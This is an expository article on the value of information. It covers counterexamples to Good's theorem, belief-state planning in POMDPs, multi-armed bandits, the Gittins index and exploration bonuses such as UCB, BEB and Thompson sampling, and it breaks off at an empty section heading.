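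Free information can harm an agent that updates correctly if the agent can't tell exactly what it has observed. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock face with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring numbers, so if the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is actually odd. When the number is even, the agent becomes equally confident that it is odd. If a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, an agent that looks will always buy the losing bet, while one that doesn't look will buy neither.

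The agent could work out that the middle number is the right one only if it knew exactly which three numbers its glance had left open, and Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance needn't reveal this. The example also depends on how the agent divides its confidence among the three numbers. If it gives 0.8 to the right number and 0.1 to each neighbour, it will buy the winning bet. The bets can be priced so that the glance does harm only if each neighbour gets more than 0.25.

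Ahmed and Salow propose instead that in such cases an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Looking is usually a way to do this, but not here. A computer that detected the hand's position and placed the right bet would serve the agent better than looking would.

### Infinitely many possible results

Probabilities are countably additive if, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists require this only for finite lists, which allows an agent to regard every positive whole number as equally likely to be drawn. Each number then has a probability of zero, although one of them is certain to be drawn.

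In the door example, this can make free information harmful. Suppose a machine prints a whole number. If the prize is on the left, it prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the prize is on the right, it prints any positive whole number, all equally likely. Each number then has a positive probability if the prize is on the left and zero probability if it is on the right. Whichever number appears, the agent becomes certain that the prize is on the left and opens that door. It can foresee this before the number appears, yet at that point it gives the left door only an even chance. Reading the number therefore lowers its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.5.

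The proof of Good's theorem fails at the step that sums *g(a, o)* over all the results. Every term is zero for opening the right door, although the expected reward of that act is 0.5.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have studied how probabilities of this kind lead agents to avoid free information. In a passage that Neth quotes, they write that the only theory they know of that never permits paying to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive prior that adds up to one. This exception concerns idealised models, because a real sensor with finitely many possible readings can't produce an infinite list of results.

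### When looking changes the situation

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz adapts a simple example from Bradley and Steele. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, but a free plot summary would reveal the villain. Suppose the novel has a utility of 10 if the reader doesn't know the ending and 4 if they do, while the biography has a utility of 6. After reading the summary, the reader will choose the biography and be 4 worse off. They can't undo the loss by ignoring what they have learned.

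In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent must take a black box or a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks either prediction equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, for an expected $1. If it does look, it will infer that the predictor expected this and take the black box. By its present estimate, that box contains an expected $0.50, so it should prefer not to look. Whatever the weather, looking changes the agent's choice only because the agent learns that it looked.

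Free information can also harm an agent that benefits from being predicted correctly. Suppose a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she expects the agent to take without evidence. If the agent picks a box without evidence, it can count on getting the dollar. If it first reads a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability, it will follow the note and expect only $0.90.

These two calculations assume causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates, has a different exception that arises in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An agent that looks inside the closed box before choosing will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will have foreseen that. Looking is therefore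 strong evidence that the million isn't there, so evidential decision theory recommends not looking.

Ahmed and Salow state the usual condition that making an observation must not affect any event on which an act's success depends. This is not quite enough, because the rain example meets the condition, since looking has no effect on what is already in the boxes. The theorem also requires that the agent learn nothing from its decision to look that would change its choice.

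### When others know what the agent knows

Wheeler reproduces a game from Martin Osborne's textbook in which a player is worse off for being informed. The game has two equally likely states. The first player chooses Top or Bottom without knowing the state. At the same time, the second player either plays steady or guesses the state. With one of Osborne's parameters set at 0.1, the payoffs to the first and second player are as follows.

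| | Second plays steady | Second guesses correctly | Second guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| First plays Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, a guess is right half the time. Guessing gives the second player an expected payoff of 1.5 against Bottom and 0.15 against Top, both less than playing steady gives. The second player therefore plays steady, the first plays Bottom, and each gets 2.

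Now suppose that the second player learns the state and the first player knows this. A correct guess is better for the second player than playing steady, whatever the first player does. The first player foresees the guess and plays Top, so the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than without the information. Ignoring the information would leave the second player with even less, because playing steady against Top yields only 0.2. But if the second player had learned the state in secret, the first would still have played Bottom and the second would have got 3.

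The used-car market, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970, has a similar difficulty. Buyers know that dealers can tell good cars from bad ones, so they fear paying a good car's price for a bad car and may refuse to buy. Warranties help by giving buyers some assurance of what the dealer knows. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as buyers would also remove the dealers' advantage.

News can do harm even when everybody receives it and nobody has an advantage. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can destroy insurance. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and a storm will destroy one of the crops, with either equally likely. If a farmer's utility is the square root of what they have left, each has an expected utility of 5 if they don't share. If they agree to share the surviving crop, each is sure of 50, which has a utility of 7.07.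 But if, before they sign, a public forecast names the farm that will lose its crop, the other farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5. A forecast after they sign does not do this harm, and an early one could be worth having if it let a farmer save the crop.

### When the later self has different aims

The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that people who put too much weight on the present may rationally choose to stay ignorant. Suppose that smoking tomorrow would give a person a pleasure of 4 and a later harm of 6 or 14, with equal odds. Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, and the person counts them in full. Tomorrow, the pleasure will be immediate, and the person will count the harm at half its size.

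If they don't learn how great the harm is, they will compare a pleasure of 4 with 5, half the expected harm, and not smoke. If they learn that the harm is 14, they still won't smoke. But if they learn that it is only 6, they will count it as 3 and smoke, which is a net loss of 2 by the values they hold today. Learning the risk therefore has an expected value of −1. Unlike Ann, this person updates perfectly, but their later self uses the correct belief to pursue aims they don't share today.

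Such a person is sometimes better off learning the facts. If the harm were either 2 or 18, learning that it was 2 would lead them to smoke with a net gain of 2, and the information would be worth 1. Learning the facts could also do no harm if the person could bind their later self to a plan, because they could decide today to smoke only if the harm was less than 4. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who had reason to protect himself against what he would do after hearing the Sirens.

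### Whether every exception hides a cost

One reply, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore and rejects, is that every exception involves a hidden cost of learning. On this view, once the agent identifies the cost, it can weigh it against the benefits as usual, and the theorem still holds.

One way to test this is to use Ye's definition, which counts evidence as free if neither gathering it nor what it turns out to be affects the utility of any outcome in the decision. The plot summary isn't free, because it makes reading the novel less enjoyable. The reply succeeds here, as it does for evidence that takes time to gather or causes distress, because the reader can subtract the lost suspense from the summary's value just as they would subtract a fee.

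The World Cup bet is different, because winning it is worth the same whether or not the person has seen the coin. The same is true of Ann's bets, the two lotteries, the clock and the printed number. In these cases one can identify the supposed cost only by working out what the agent will choose after looking and finding that it does worse. If these losses counted as costs, free information could never harm an agent, however badly the agent reasoned. The theorem would then be true by definition and would no longer be a reason to look.

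For games, the reply is partly right. The first player's switch from Bottom to Top makes the second player worse off, and the second player can weigh that loss like any other. But the loss arises only because the first player knows that the second has looked. A secret look would be worth 1. Osborne holds that more information can make a player worse off only in a game, because a person deciding alone can always ignore it. Wheeler's bet is a counterexample if the person judges each option by its lowest expected value and can't commit to a plan in advance.

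### Limited ability and unfavourable situations

A learning agent may fail to meet several of the premises because its abilities are limited. It may update badly, or have reason to think that it will. Its sensors may not tell it exactly what it has observed, and it may be unable to form precise probabilities or to hold its later self to its present aims. Better training or instruments could reduce the problems with updating and sensors, and the ability to commit to a plan would help with all of these problems. Risk-weighted preferences concern what the agent wants, not what it can do, but they make free information harmful only if the agent also can't keep to its plan. Limited ability protects the agent from failures of countable additivity, since an agent with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many results.

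The remaining premises fail because of the agent's situation. Spoilers, predictors, opponents and collapsing insurance markets can harm even an agent that reasons perfectly. Greater skill may make things worse. In Osborne's game, the second player does worse with the information because the first expects them to use it well. If the first player knew that the second couldn't understand the information, the first would still play Bottom and each would get 2.

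## Exploration that pays for itself over many decisions

If an agent will choose many times, an early discovery can improve every later choice rather than just one, so it may be worth giving up some reward at the start to explore. The agent can work out how much to give up by planning over the beliefs it might come to have, using rewards as its only measure of value.

### Planning over beliefs

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent sees the current state, and that state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. An agent in a POMDP can't see the state, but it always knows its own belief state, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains how this turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an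 action is its average over the possible states, weighted by those probabilities. The next belief depends on chance only through what the agent observes, because Bayes' rule determines the new belief once the observation arrives.

Let *V*ₙ(*b*) be the most reward that the agent can expect from belief *b* with *n* decisions left. It obeys the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

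$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\, R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{n-1}(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here *R(b, a)* is the average reward for action *a*, and *b*ₐ,ₒ is the belief after taking that action and observing *o*. The value is zero when no decisions are left, so the agent can use backward induction, starting with the last decision, where only the immediate reward matters, and working back to the first. If there is no last decision, the same function *V* appears on both sides of the equation.

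The two folded slips of paper, which reveal the prize only in combination, show what this adds to valuing observations one at a time. Suppose again that unfolding each one subtracts 0.01 from the agent's reward and that there is no discounting. After reading one slip, the agent needs only the other to find the prize, so its belief is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Before it reads either, its belief is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Reading the first slip is valuable because the agent can then read the second. Since 0.98 is more than the 0.6 from taking the exit, the agent unfolds both.

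The Bellman equation contains no reward for knowledge, but a Bayes-optimal agent still explores because informative actions lead to beliefs from which it can expect more reward. It doesn't investigate what it can't use, such as the coin under the cup. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in general, optimal exploration removes uncertainty only when doing so increases later reward.

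The idea has roots in engineering papers from 1960 and 1961, in which the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described dual control. A controller with incomplete knowledge of the machine it runs has to use each signal both to steer the machine and to find out how it responds, and the best signal for one purpose may be a poor one for the other. For reinforcement learning, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites work by Martin in 1967 and by Michael Duff in 2002. Duff's Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process covers an agent that can observe its current state but doesn't know how its actions change that state or what rewards they bring. The current state and the agent's beliefs about these unknowns together make up the state of a larger problem, whose rules the agent does know. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez et al., 2012) points out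 that an agent that solves the larger problem acts optimally in the original one, given its beliefs.

An agent that has to learn the rules generally collects less reward than one that knew them from the start, and an agent with a badly mistaken prior may explore in the wrong places or not at all.

### Planning without expecting to learn

Open-loop planning provides a baseline for measuring what the agent gains by learning. An open-loop planner predicts how the world will change but assumes that no later observation will affect its choices. Its value function is

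$$V^{\text{open}}_n(b) = \max_a \big[\, R(b,a) + \gamma\, V^{\text{open}}_{n-1}(\bar b_a) \big]$$

where *b̄*ₐ is the belief that the agent would have after action *a* if it observed nothing. The many-step value of information is the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value:

$$\text{VOI}_n(b) = V_n(b) - V^{\text{open}}_n(b)$$

This again gives 0.2 for a single free look at the sign with *q* = 0.8. Wei proves that the difference is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem.

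This way of defining the value of information comes from Flaspohler, Roy and Fisher (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Macro-Action Discovery in POMDPs using the Value of Information*. The one difference is that their version compares observing now with skipping only the current observation, after which the agent may observe again. It therefore measures the value of the current observation alone, while the version above measures the combined value of all future observations. Wei nevertheless describes the two as the same.

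An agent that plans in an open-loop way but updates its beliefs when observations arrive will use any information it happens to receive, but it will never give up reward to get some. Some planners make the opposite error. To save computation, they assume that the state will become fully visible after the next step, so they also see no reason to seek information. Suppose that consulting the sign reduces reward by 0.05 and lifting the cup carries no penalty. The planner expects to know where the prize is after either action, so it values the sign at 0.95 and the cup at 1. It lifts the cup, learns nothing about the prize, and has the same reason to lift the cup again. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that planners of this kind are suboptimal whenever an available observation is worth more than the reward given up to get it.

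### One familiar arm and one untried arm

The standard setting for studying repeated choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each arm pays out with its own probability, which the gambler may not know, and a pull used on one arm can't be used on another. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) gives a medical version, in which the arms are treatments and each new patient receives one of them.

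Suppose that there are two arms and no discounting. The familiar arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6. The agent has never tried the other, and it regards every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. After *s* successes and *f* failures on that arm, Bayes' rule gives the next pull a probability of success of

$$m = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The probability is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

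With one pull left, the agent should choose the familiar arm, which has the higher probability of reward (0.6), because the agent will have no chance to use what it learns.

With two pulls left, the familiar arm twice gives 1.2. If the agent tries the new arm first and it pays, the agent pulls it again for an expected 0.667. If it doesn't pay, the agent returns to the familiar arm for 0.6. The total is

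$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.133$$

so the agent should not explore.

If the agent has three pulls left and the new arm succeeds on the first, the remaining two pulls are worth 2/3 + (2/3) × 0.75 + (1/3) × 0.6 = 1.367, because a second success raises the probability to 0.75 and the agent returns to the familiar arm after a failure. Trying the new arm first is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than the 1.8 from the familiar arm.

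With four pulls left, exploring gives a higher total than pulling the familiar arm. The totals in the table are calculated backwards from the last pull, and each assumes that the agent makes the best choice it can on every later pull. The table omits records after which the familiar arm is clearly better.

| Record on the new arm | Pulls left | Chance that it pays next | Total if the agent pulls it next | Total if the agent pulls the familiar arm next |
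|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 successes | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 success | 3 | 0.667 | 2.067 | 1.967 |
| 1 failure | 3 | 0.333 | 1.533 | 1.8 |
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 2.433 | 2.4 |

The bottom row uses the two rows above it: 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.067 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.433.

We can also calculate the loss and gain from exploring separately. The first pull of the new arm always lowers expected reward by 0.1. An agent that pulled the new arm once and then used the familiar arm regardless of the result would expect a total reward of 2.3 over four pulls. An agent that responds to the result expects 2.433, so responding adds 0.133.

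| Pulls left | Cost of the first try | Value of responding to results | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.083 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.187 | 0.087 |

The immediate reward the agent gives up by exploring stays the same, while the benefit increases with the number of choices still to come. Part of the benefit comes from learning more than once. If the agent had to commit to one arm after the first result, exploring with four pulls left would give exactly 2.4, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either plan.

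With five pulls left, the two versions of the value of information also give different values. The optimal total is 3.087. An agent that could not respond to any result would get 3, so all future observations together are worth 0.087. An agent that missed only the first observation could pull the familiar arm once and then explore with four pulls left, for a total of 3.033. The first observation is therefore worth 0.053 by the measure that Flaspohler and colleagues use.

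The exploring agent will probably be disappointed, since the new arm has only a 40 per cent chance of being better than the familiar one. If the new arm's true payout probability is 0.5, the optimal plan for four pulls yields 2.21 on average, less than the 2.4 from playing safe. If it is 0.9, the plan yields 3.43. The advantage of 0.033 is an average over all possible payout probabilities, weighted by the prior. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) calls it a myth that the Bayes-optimal design is best by every standard, and shows that other designs do better for some true probabilities.

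### The Gittins index

Backward induction becomes unwieldy when there are many untried arms, because the agent has to plan for every combination of records. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones published a method that avoids this for an agent that discounts later rewards by a constant factor γ and can keep pulling arms indefinitely. The method gives each arm a number that depends only on that arm's record, and the optimal policy is to pull the arm with the highest number every time.

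This number is the Gittins index. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, defines it by comparison with a safe arm that pays a fixed λ on every pull. The agent may pull the uncertain arm for as long as it likes and then switch to the safe arm for good. If λ is low, it should try the uncertain arm first, and if λ is high, it should go straight to the safe one. The index is the λ at which it is indifferent. For an arm that pays 1 or 0, the advantage of the uncertain arm over the safe one obeys a small Bellman equation:

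$$W(s,f) = \max\big\{0,\; m - \lambda + \gamma\,[\,m\,W(s+1,f) + (1-m)\,W(s,f+1)\,]\big\}$$

Edwards solves this by backward induction for a trial value of λ, moves λ up or down according to the answer, and repeats until the gap is small enough.

Chakravorty and Mahajan give an equivalent definition as the best rate of return that any stopping rule can achieve:

$$\nu = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\big[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{E\big[\sum_{t<\tau} \gamma^t\big]}$$

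The numerator is the discounted reward that the agent collects before it stops at time τ, and the denominator is the discounted number of pulls. For an untried arm with a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, stopping at the first failure gives 1.73/2.56 = 0.677. A better rule is to keep pulling after a failure if the arm has a good record, and the best possible rule gives about 0.703.

So the index is about 0.703, although the arm's chance of paying on the next pull is only 0.5. The agent should choose this arm over one that it knows will pay 70 per cent of the time. Goel and Goodman (2009), in *Uncertainty*, give the rule of thumb that a discount factor of 1 − 1/*T* corresponds to planning for about *T* periods, so 0.9 means roughly ten pulls. A less patient agent has less use for information. With γ = 0.75, or about four pulls, the index falls to 0.621, according to a table from Gittins's 1979 paper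 that *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces. With γ = 0.99, it rises to about 0.87.

Two simpler problems, which Edwards uses as starting bounds, provide a quick check on the figure of 0.703. If the agent had to commit after one pull, the point of indifference would be 0.636. If one pull revealed the arm's exact payout probability, it would be 0.760. The true index has to lie between these two values because real pulls reveal the probability gradually.

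The theorem requires that the agent pull one arm at a time, that the other arms stay as they were, and that no arm's results provide information about another. The agent can then leave an arm and find it unchanged later, which is why comparing the arms one at a time loses nothing. The theorem also requires constant discounting and an endless future, as Lattimore (2015) explains in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. In one of Lattimore's examples with a limited number of pulls, an index rule adapted to that limit switches to the second arm once its expected payout exceeds 0.082, while the optimal policy switches only when it exceeds 0.116. The practical difference may be slight, since the two behaved almost identically in Lattimore's simulations with two arms and few pulls.

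### Stopping for good while still wrong

An optimal agent doesn't necessarily find out which arm is best. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a shop that has to choose between two prices without knowing how well goods will sell at either. The shop should experiment for a while, but with some probability it will settle permanently on the less profitable price, an outcome economists call incomplete learning.

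Suppose γ = 0.9 and, of the two arms above, the familiar one gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the new one has a uniform prior. The new arm's index is 0.703, which is higher than 0.6, so the agent tries it. If that pull fails, the index drops to about 0.50 and the agent switches to the familiar arm. Pulling the familiar arm provides no information about the new one, so the agent's belief and choice never change again.

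The probability that the new arm is better and fails on the first pull is

$$\int_{0.6}^{1} (1-\theta)\,d\theta = 0.08$$

where θ is its true payout probability. Since the new arm is better with probability 0.4, the agent gives up on a better arm after a single pull in one case out of five, and longer runs of bad luck add further cases. An arm that pays nine times in ten still has a one-in-ten chance of failing first, and the agent would then lose an average of 0.3 on every later pull.

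The agent is reasoning correctly here. After the failure, it still gives the new arm a 16 per cent chance of being the better one. It stops because another try would lower the expected reward on the next pull by 0.27, and the discounted expected benefit of a possible discovery is smaller than that. An agent that valued accurate beliefs for their own sake would have a reason to continue, but this one values only payouts.

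Later economists and statisticians extended Rothschild's result to more arms and other kinds of reward. Jacko stresses that the result depends on discounting, and cites Frank Kelly's 1981 proof that the corresponding index rule without discounting does lead to complete learning. If future rewards count as much as present ones and the decisions never end, even a small chance that another arm is better eventually justifies trying it again.

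### Why agents can rarely compute the optimum

Edwards argues that the Gittins index is easier to calculate than its reputation suggests, at least for common kinds of arm. The calculation can't follow an arm's possible records forever, so it has to stop after some number of pulls and treat the agent as learning nothing more. For the untried arm with γ = 0.9, looking 20 pulls ahead gives the index to within about 0.008, and looking 60 ahead gives it to within 0.0001. A more patient agent requires looking further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the error is still about 0.006 after 200 pulls. Even so, an ordinary workstation took just over four minutes to produce a table for all 5,151 records that one arm can have after up to 100 pulls.

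With ten untried arms and up to 100 pulls shared between them, backward induction would have to give a value to each of about 3 × 10²² possible combinations of records. The index needs only the same table of 5,151 numbers for all ten arms. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) notes that in trials, one table is enough for any number of treatments with the same prior.

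Most problems can't be split up this way. When a robot walks down a corridor, its position changes, and so do its other options. What it learns about one door may also tell it something about the next. It then has to plan over whole beliefs, and Flaspohler and colleagues explain that the number of beliefs it might reach grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has two possible observations, a fixed plan can lead to about a million sequences of observations after 20 steps and a billion after 30. The number of beliefs grows much more slowly for bandits with payouts of 1 or 0, because only the counts of successes and failures matter and many sequences share the same counts.

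An agent that must also learn the rules of its world has an even larger space of possible beliefs. Its belief covers the probability of every outcome of every action in every state, and these probabilities vary continuously, so no table could list all the beliefs it might have. Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-CPACE*, describe the exact Bayes-optimal policy as intractable. They instead calculate values for a finite sample of states, beliefs and actions, assuming that nearby points have similar values. Guez and colleagues' method samples possible worlds and simulates what would happen in each. It approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of samples grows without limit, but a real planner can take only a limited number.

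Estimating the value of information can reduce the computation needed for planning. An open-loop plan, which ignores observations, has only one belief to consider at each step. Flaspohler and colleagues therefore have their planner ignore observations wherever they are worth less than a chosen threshold, and they prove a limit on how much reward this can lose. In their example, a marine robot tracks a drifting plankton bloom. Where the current is steady, the robot can predict the bloom's movement well enough without measuring it, and far from any beach it may not need to know the bloom's exact position. In their simulations, the simplified planner sometimes collected more reward than one that tried to respond to every observation, because the latter relied on worse approximations.

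Even these methods need a model of the world that the agent can simulate. Learning programs often lack one, or have no time to use it, so designers commonly either add an easily computed bonus for trying uncertain actions or train a network to explore.

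## Exploration bonuses that approximate the value of information

An agent that can't plan over every belief it might reach can instead add a bonus to each action's expected reward for what the action might teach it, then take the action with the highest total. The bonuses in this section are meant to represent extra future reward, so we can check them against the Bayes-optimal policy. The test case is again a familiar arm that pays with probability 0.6 and an untried arm with a uniform prior. The optimal agent tries the untried arm only if it has at least four pulls left.

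### Perfect information as a bonus

In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the discounted total reward it will get if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) replaces each estimate with a probability distribution and uses the distributions to calculate an exploration bonus.

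Suppose the agent could learn the true Q-value *q* of one action. This would help only if it changed the agent's choice. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the expected Q-values of the actions that currently look best and second best. The gain from learning *q* is

$$\text{Gain}(q) = \begin{cases} q - m_1 & \text{if the action is not the current best and } q > m_1 \\ m_2 - q & \text{if the action is the current best and } q < m_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

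The bonus is the value of perfect information (VPI) about that one action, which is this gain averaged over the agent's belief about *q*. The agent takes the action with the highest *E*[*q*] + VPI.

For the untried arm, perfect information would add an average of 0.08 to each later pull, because the agent would switch to the new arm whenever its payout probability was above 0.6. The original rule uses discounted totals, but for a fixed number of pulls we can multiply 0.08 by the number remaining after the current one. With two pulls left, the new arm's score is 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58, so the agent stays with the familiar arm. With three left, the score is 0.66 and the agent explores, although exploring is only worthwhile with at least four left.

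The rule explores too early because a single pull gives much less than perfect information. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus is optimistic for this reason and suggest multiplying it by some constant. The rule also treats the actions' values as independent, so it ignores what one action reveals about another. It may stop trying an action for good while its estimate of that action is still wrong, so Dearden and colleagues could not prove that the rule always finds the best policy. In their largest test, a maze with 264 states, one version collected an average reward of 818 in the first 20,000 steps, compared with 269 for the best of the older methods.

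### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient replaces perfect information with what the agent would actually learn from one more observation. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give the rule for a problem with *T* pulls in total. On pull *t*, the agent chooses the arm with the highest

$$\mu_a + (T-t)\,v_a$$

where *μ*ₐ is the arm's expected payout and *v*ₐ is the expected increase in the highest expected payout after one pull of that arm. The rule treats the next pull as the last chance to learn and assumes that the agent will then stay with whichever arm looks best.

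If the untried arm pays out, its expected payout rises to 0.067 above the familiar arm's, so the chance of this adds 0.5 × 0.067 = 0.033 to the expected payout of each later pull. With four pulls left, the untried arm's score is 0.5 + 3 × 0.033 = 0.6, which ties with the familiar arm, and the agent prefers to explore only with five or more left. This threshold is slightly too high because the score leaves out the benefit of learning more after the first result.

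### Confidence bounds and counts

Another family of rules favours actions that might turn out to be very good. Strehl and Littman (2008) describe the general form in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. The agent computes a confidence interval for each arm's average payout and pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. The chosen arm is probably close to the best if its interval is narrow, and the agent has a lot to learn about it if the interval is wide.

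A well-known version, UCB1, scores each arm by

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where the first term is the arm's average payout so far, *N*ₐ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and *t* is the number of the current pull. The bonus is large. On pull 100, an arm with 50 earlier pulls still has a bonus of 0.43. UCB stands for upper confidence bound.

A Bayesian version, which Russo and Van Roy include in their simulations, scores an arm on pull *t* by the payout probability that the agent thinks the arm has only a 1/*t* chance of exceeding. For an arm with a uniform prior, this is 0.5 on the second pull and 0.667 on the third. The agent therefore pulls the familiar arm twice and tries the new one on the third pull, however many pulls remain. If there are only three pulls, it explores on the last one and loses an expected 0.1 for information it can't use. If the new arm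 fails, the agent tries it again on pull 7, and if it fails again, on pull 16. It never gives up on the arm permanently, unlike the discounting agent with a Gittins index, which can do so after one failure.

Confidence bounds reflect the idea that uncertainty about a promising action is worth reducing, but they don't account for how many pulls remain or how much a discovery would add to the reward from each one.

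In problems with many states, the agent can add a bonus that depends on how often it has taken each action in each state. Strehl and Littman's version is called MBIE-EB, for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, compare it with their own Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB). The two bonuses are

$$\text{MBIE-EB: } \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{BEB: } \frac{\beta}{1+n}$$

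where *n* is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and β sets the size of the bonus. For BEB, *n* also includes the imaginary observations that represent the prior, of which there are two for a uniform prior on an arm that pays 1 or 0.

BEB plans as if its beliefs will never change, which takes less computation than planning over beliefs, and adds a bonus to make up for the missing value of learning. Kolter and Ng derive the size of the bonus from the effect of one more observation, which can change the predicted next-state probabilities by at most 2/(1 + *n*) in total. If the agent looks *H* steps ahead and each reward is between 0 and 1, a bonus with β = 2*H*² is always enough to cover what the Bayes-optimal policy could gain by learning.

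They prove that, with this β, BEB is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. For |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, that number is of the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}$$

MBIE-EB has a different guarantee. On all but a limited number of steps, it performs nearly as well as the best policy for the agent's actual world, which the agent could compute only if it knew the true rules. Strehl and Littman call this PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Neither guarantee limits when the agent falls short, because it may take a long time to reach part of its world and will still have to learn about it then.

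The Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB) does not have the second guarantee. Kolter and Ng prove that no bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√*n* can have it. Their proof uses one arm that pays with probability 0.75 and a second arm with a known payout slightly below 0.75. After *n* pulls, the average payout of the first arm typically differs from 0.75 by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. A bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to make up for ordinary bad luck. With probability above 0.15, the agent switches to the worse arm and never returns, because it learns nothing more about the better one. The Bayes-optimal policy can fail in the same way, so this doesn't make BEB a poor approximation to it.

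In the running example, BEB with β = 1 gives the untried arm a score of 0.5 + 1/3 = 0.833. After one failure, the score falls to 0.333 + 0.25 = 0.583, and the agent never pulls that arm again. MBIE-EB with β = 1 leaves the arm only after three failures in a row, when the average payout is 0 and the bonus is 0.577.

The β in the theorem is much larger than the value that works best in practice. In Kolter and Ng's small test problem, with five states and *H* = 6, the theorem requires β = 72, but the best value they found was 2.5. If we set *H* = 10 in the running example, β is 200. If an arm gave a reward half the time, an agent using this β would pull it about 2,000 times before its bonus fell below 0.1.

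### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the main alternative to these rules, uses no bonus. The agent draws one possible payout probability for each arm from its current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one. The untried arm has a 40 per cent chance of being better than the familiar one, so the agent tries it with that probability. The probability falls to 16 per cent after one failure or rises to 64 per cent after one success.

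Thompson sampling is easy to carry out because the agent needs only one sample from its belief and doesn't have to estimate the value of information. It keeps trying every arm that might be best. However, as Dearden and colleagues point out, it ignores how much better an arm might be. Suppose a familiar arm pays 60 per cent of the time. One untried arm has a 40 per cent chance of paying every time, another has a 40 per cent chance of paying 61 per cent of the time, and otherwise both pay nothing. If each untried arm is compared separately with the familiar one, Thompson sampling tries both equally often, although discovering that the first is good would be worth 40 times as much per pull.

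Thompson sampling and confidence bounds also ignore actions that are useful only for the information they provide. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, one of *K* actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A further action gives at most half the best action's reward, but the size of its reward identifies the best action. Neither rule ever takes this further action, because it can't be the best. With *K* = 100, both rules try the other actions one by one and make 49.5 mistakes on average, each of which loses a reward of 1. Taking the revealing action once would lose less than 1 in total.

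### Regret per bit

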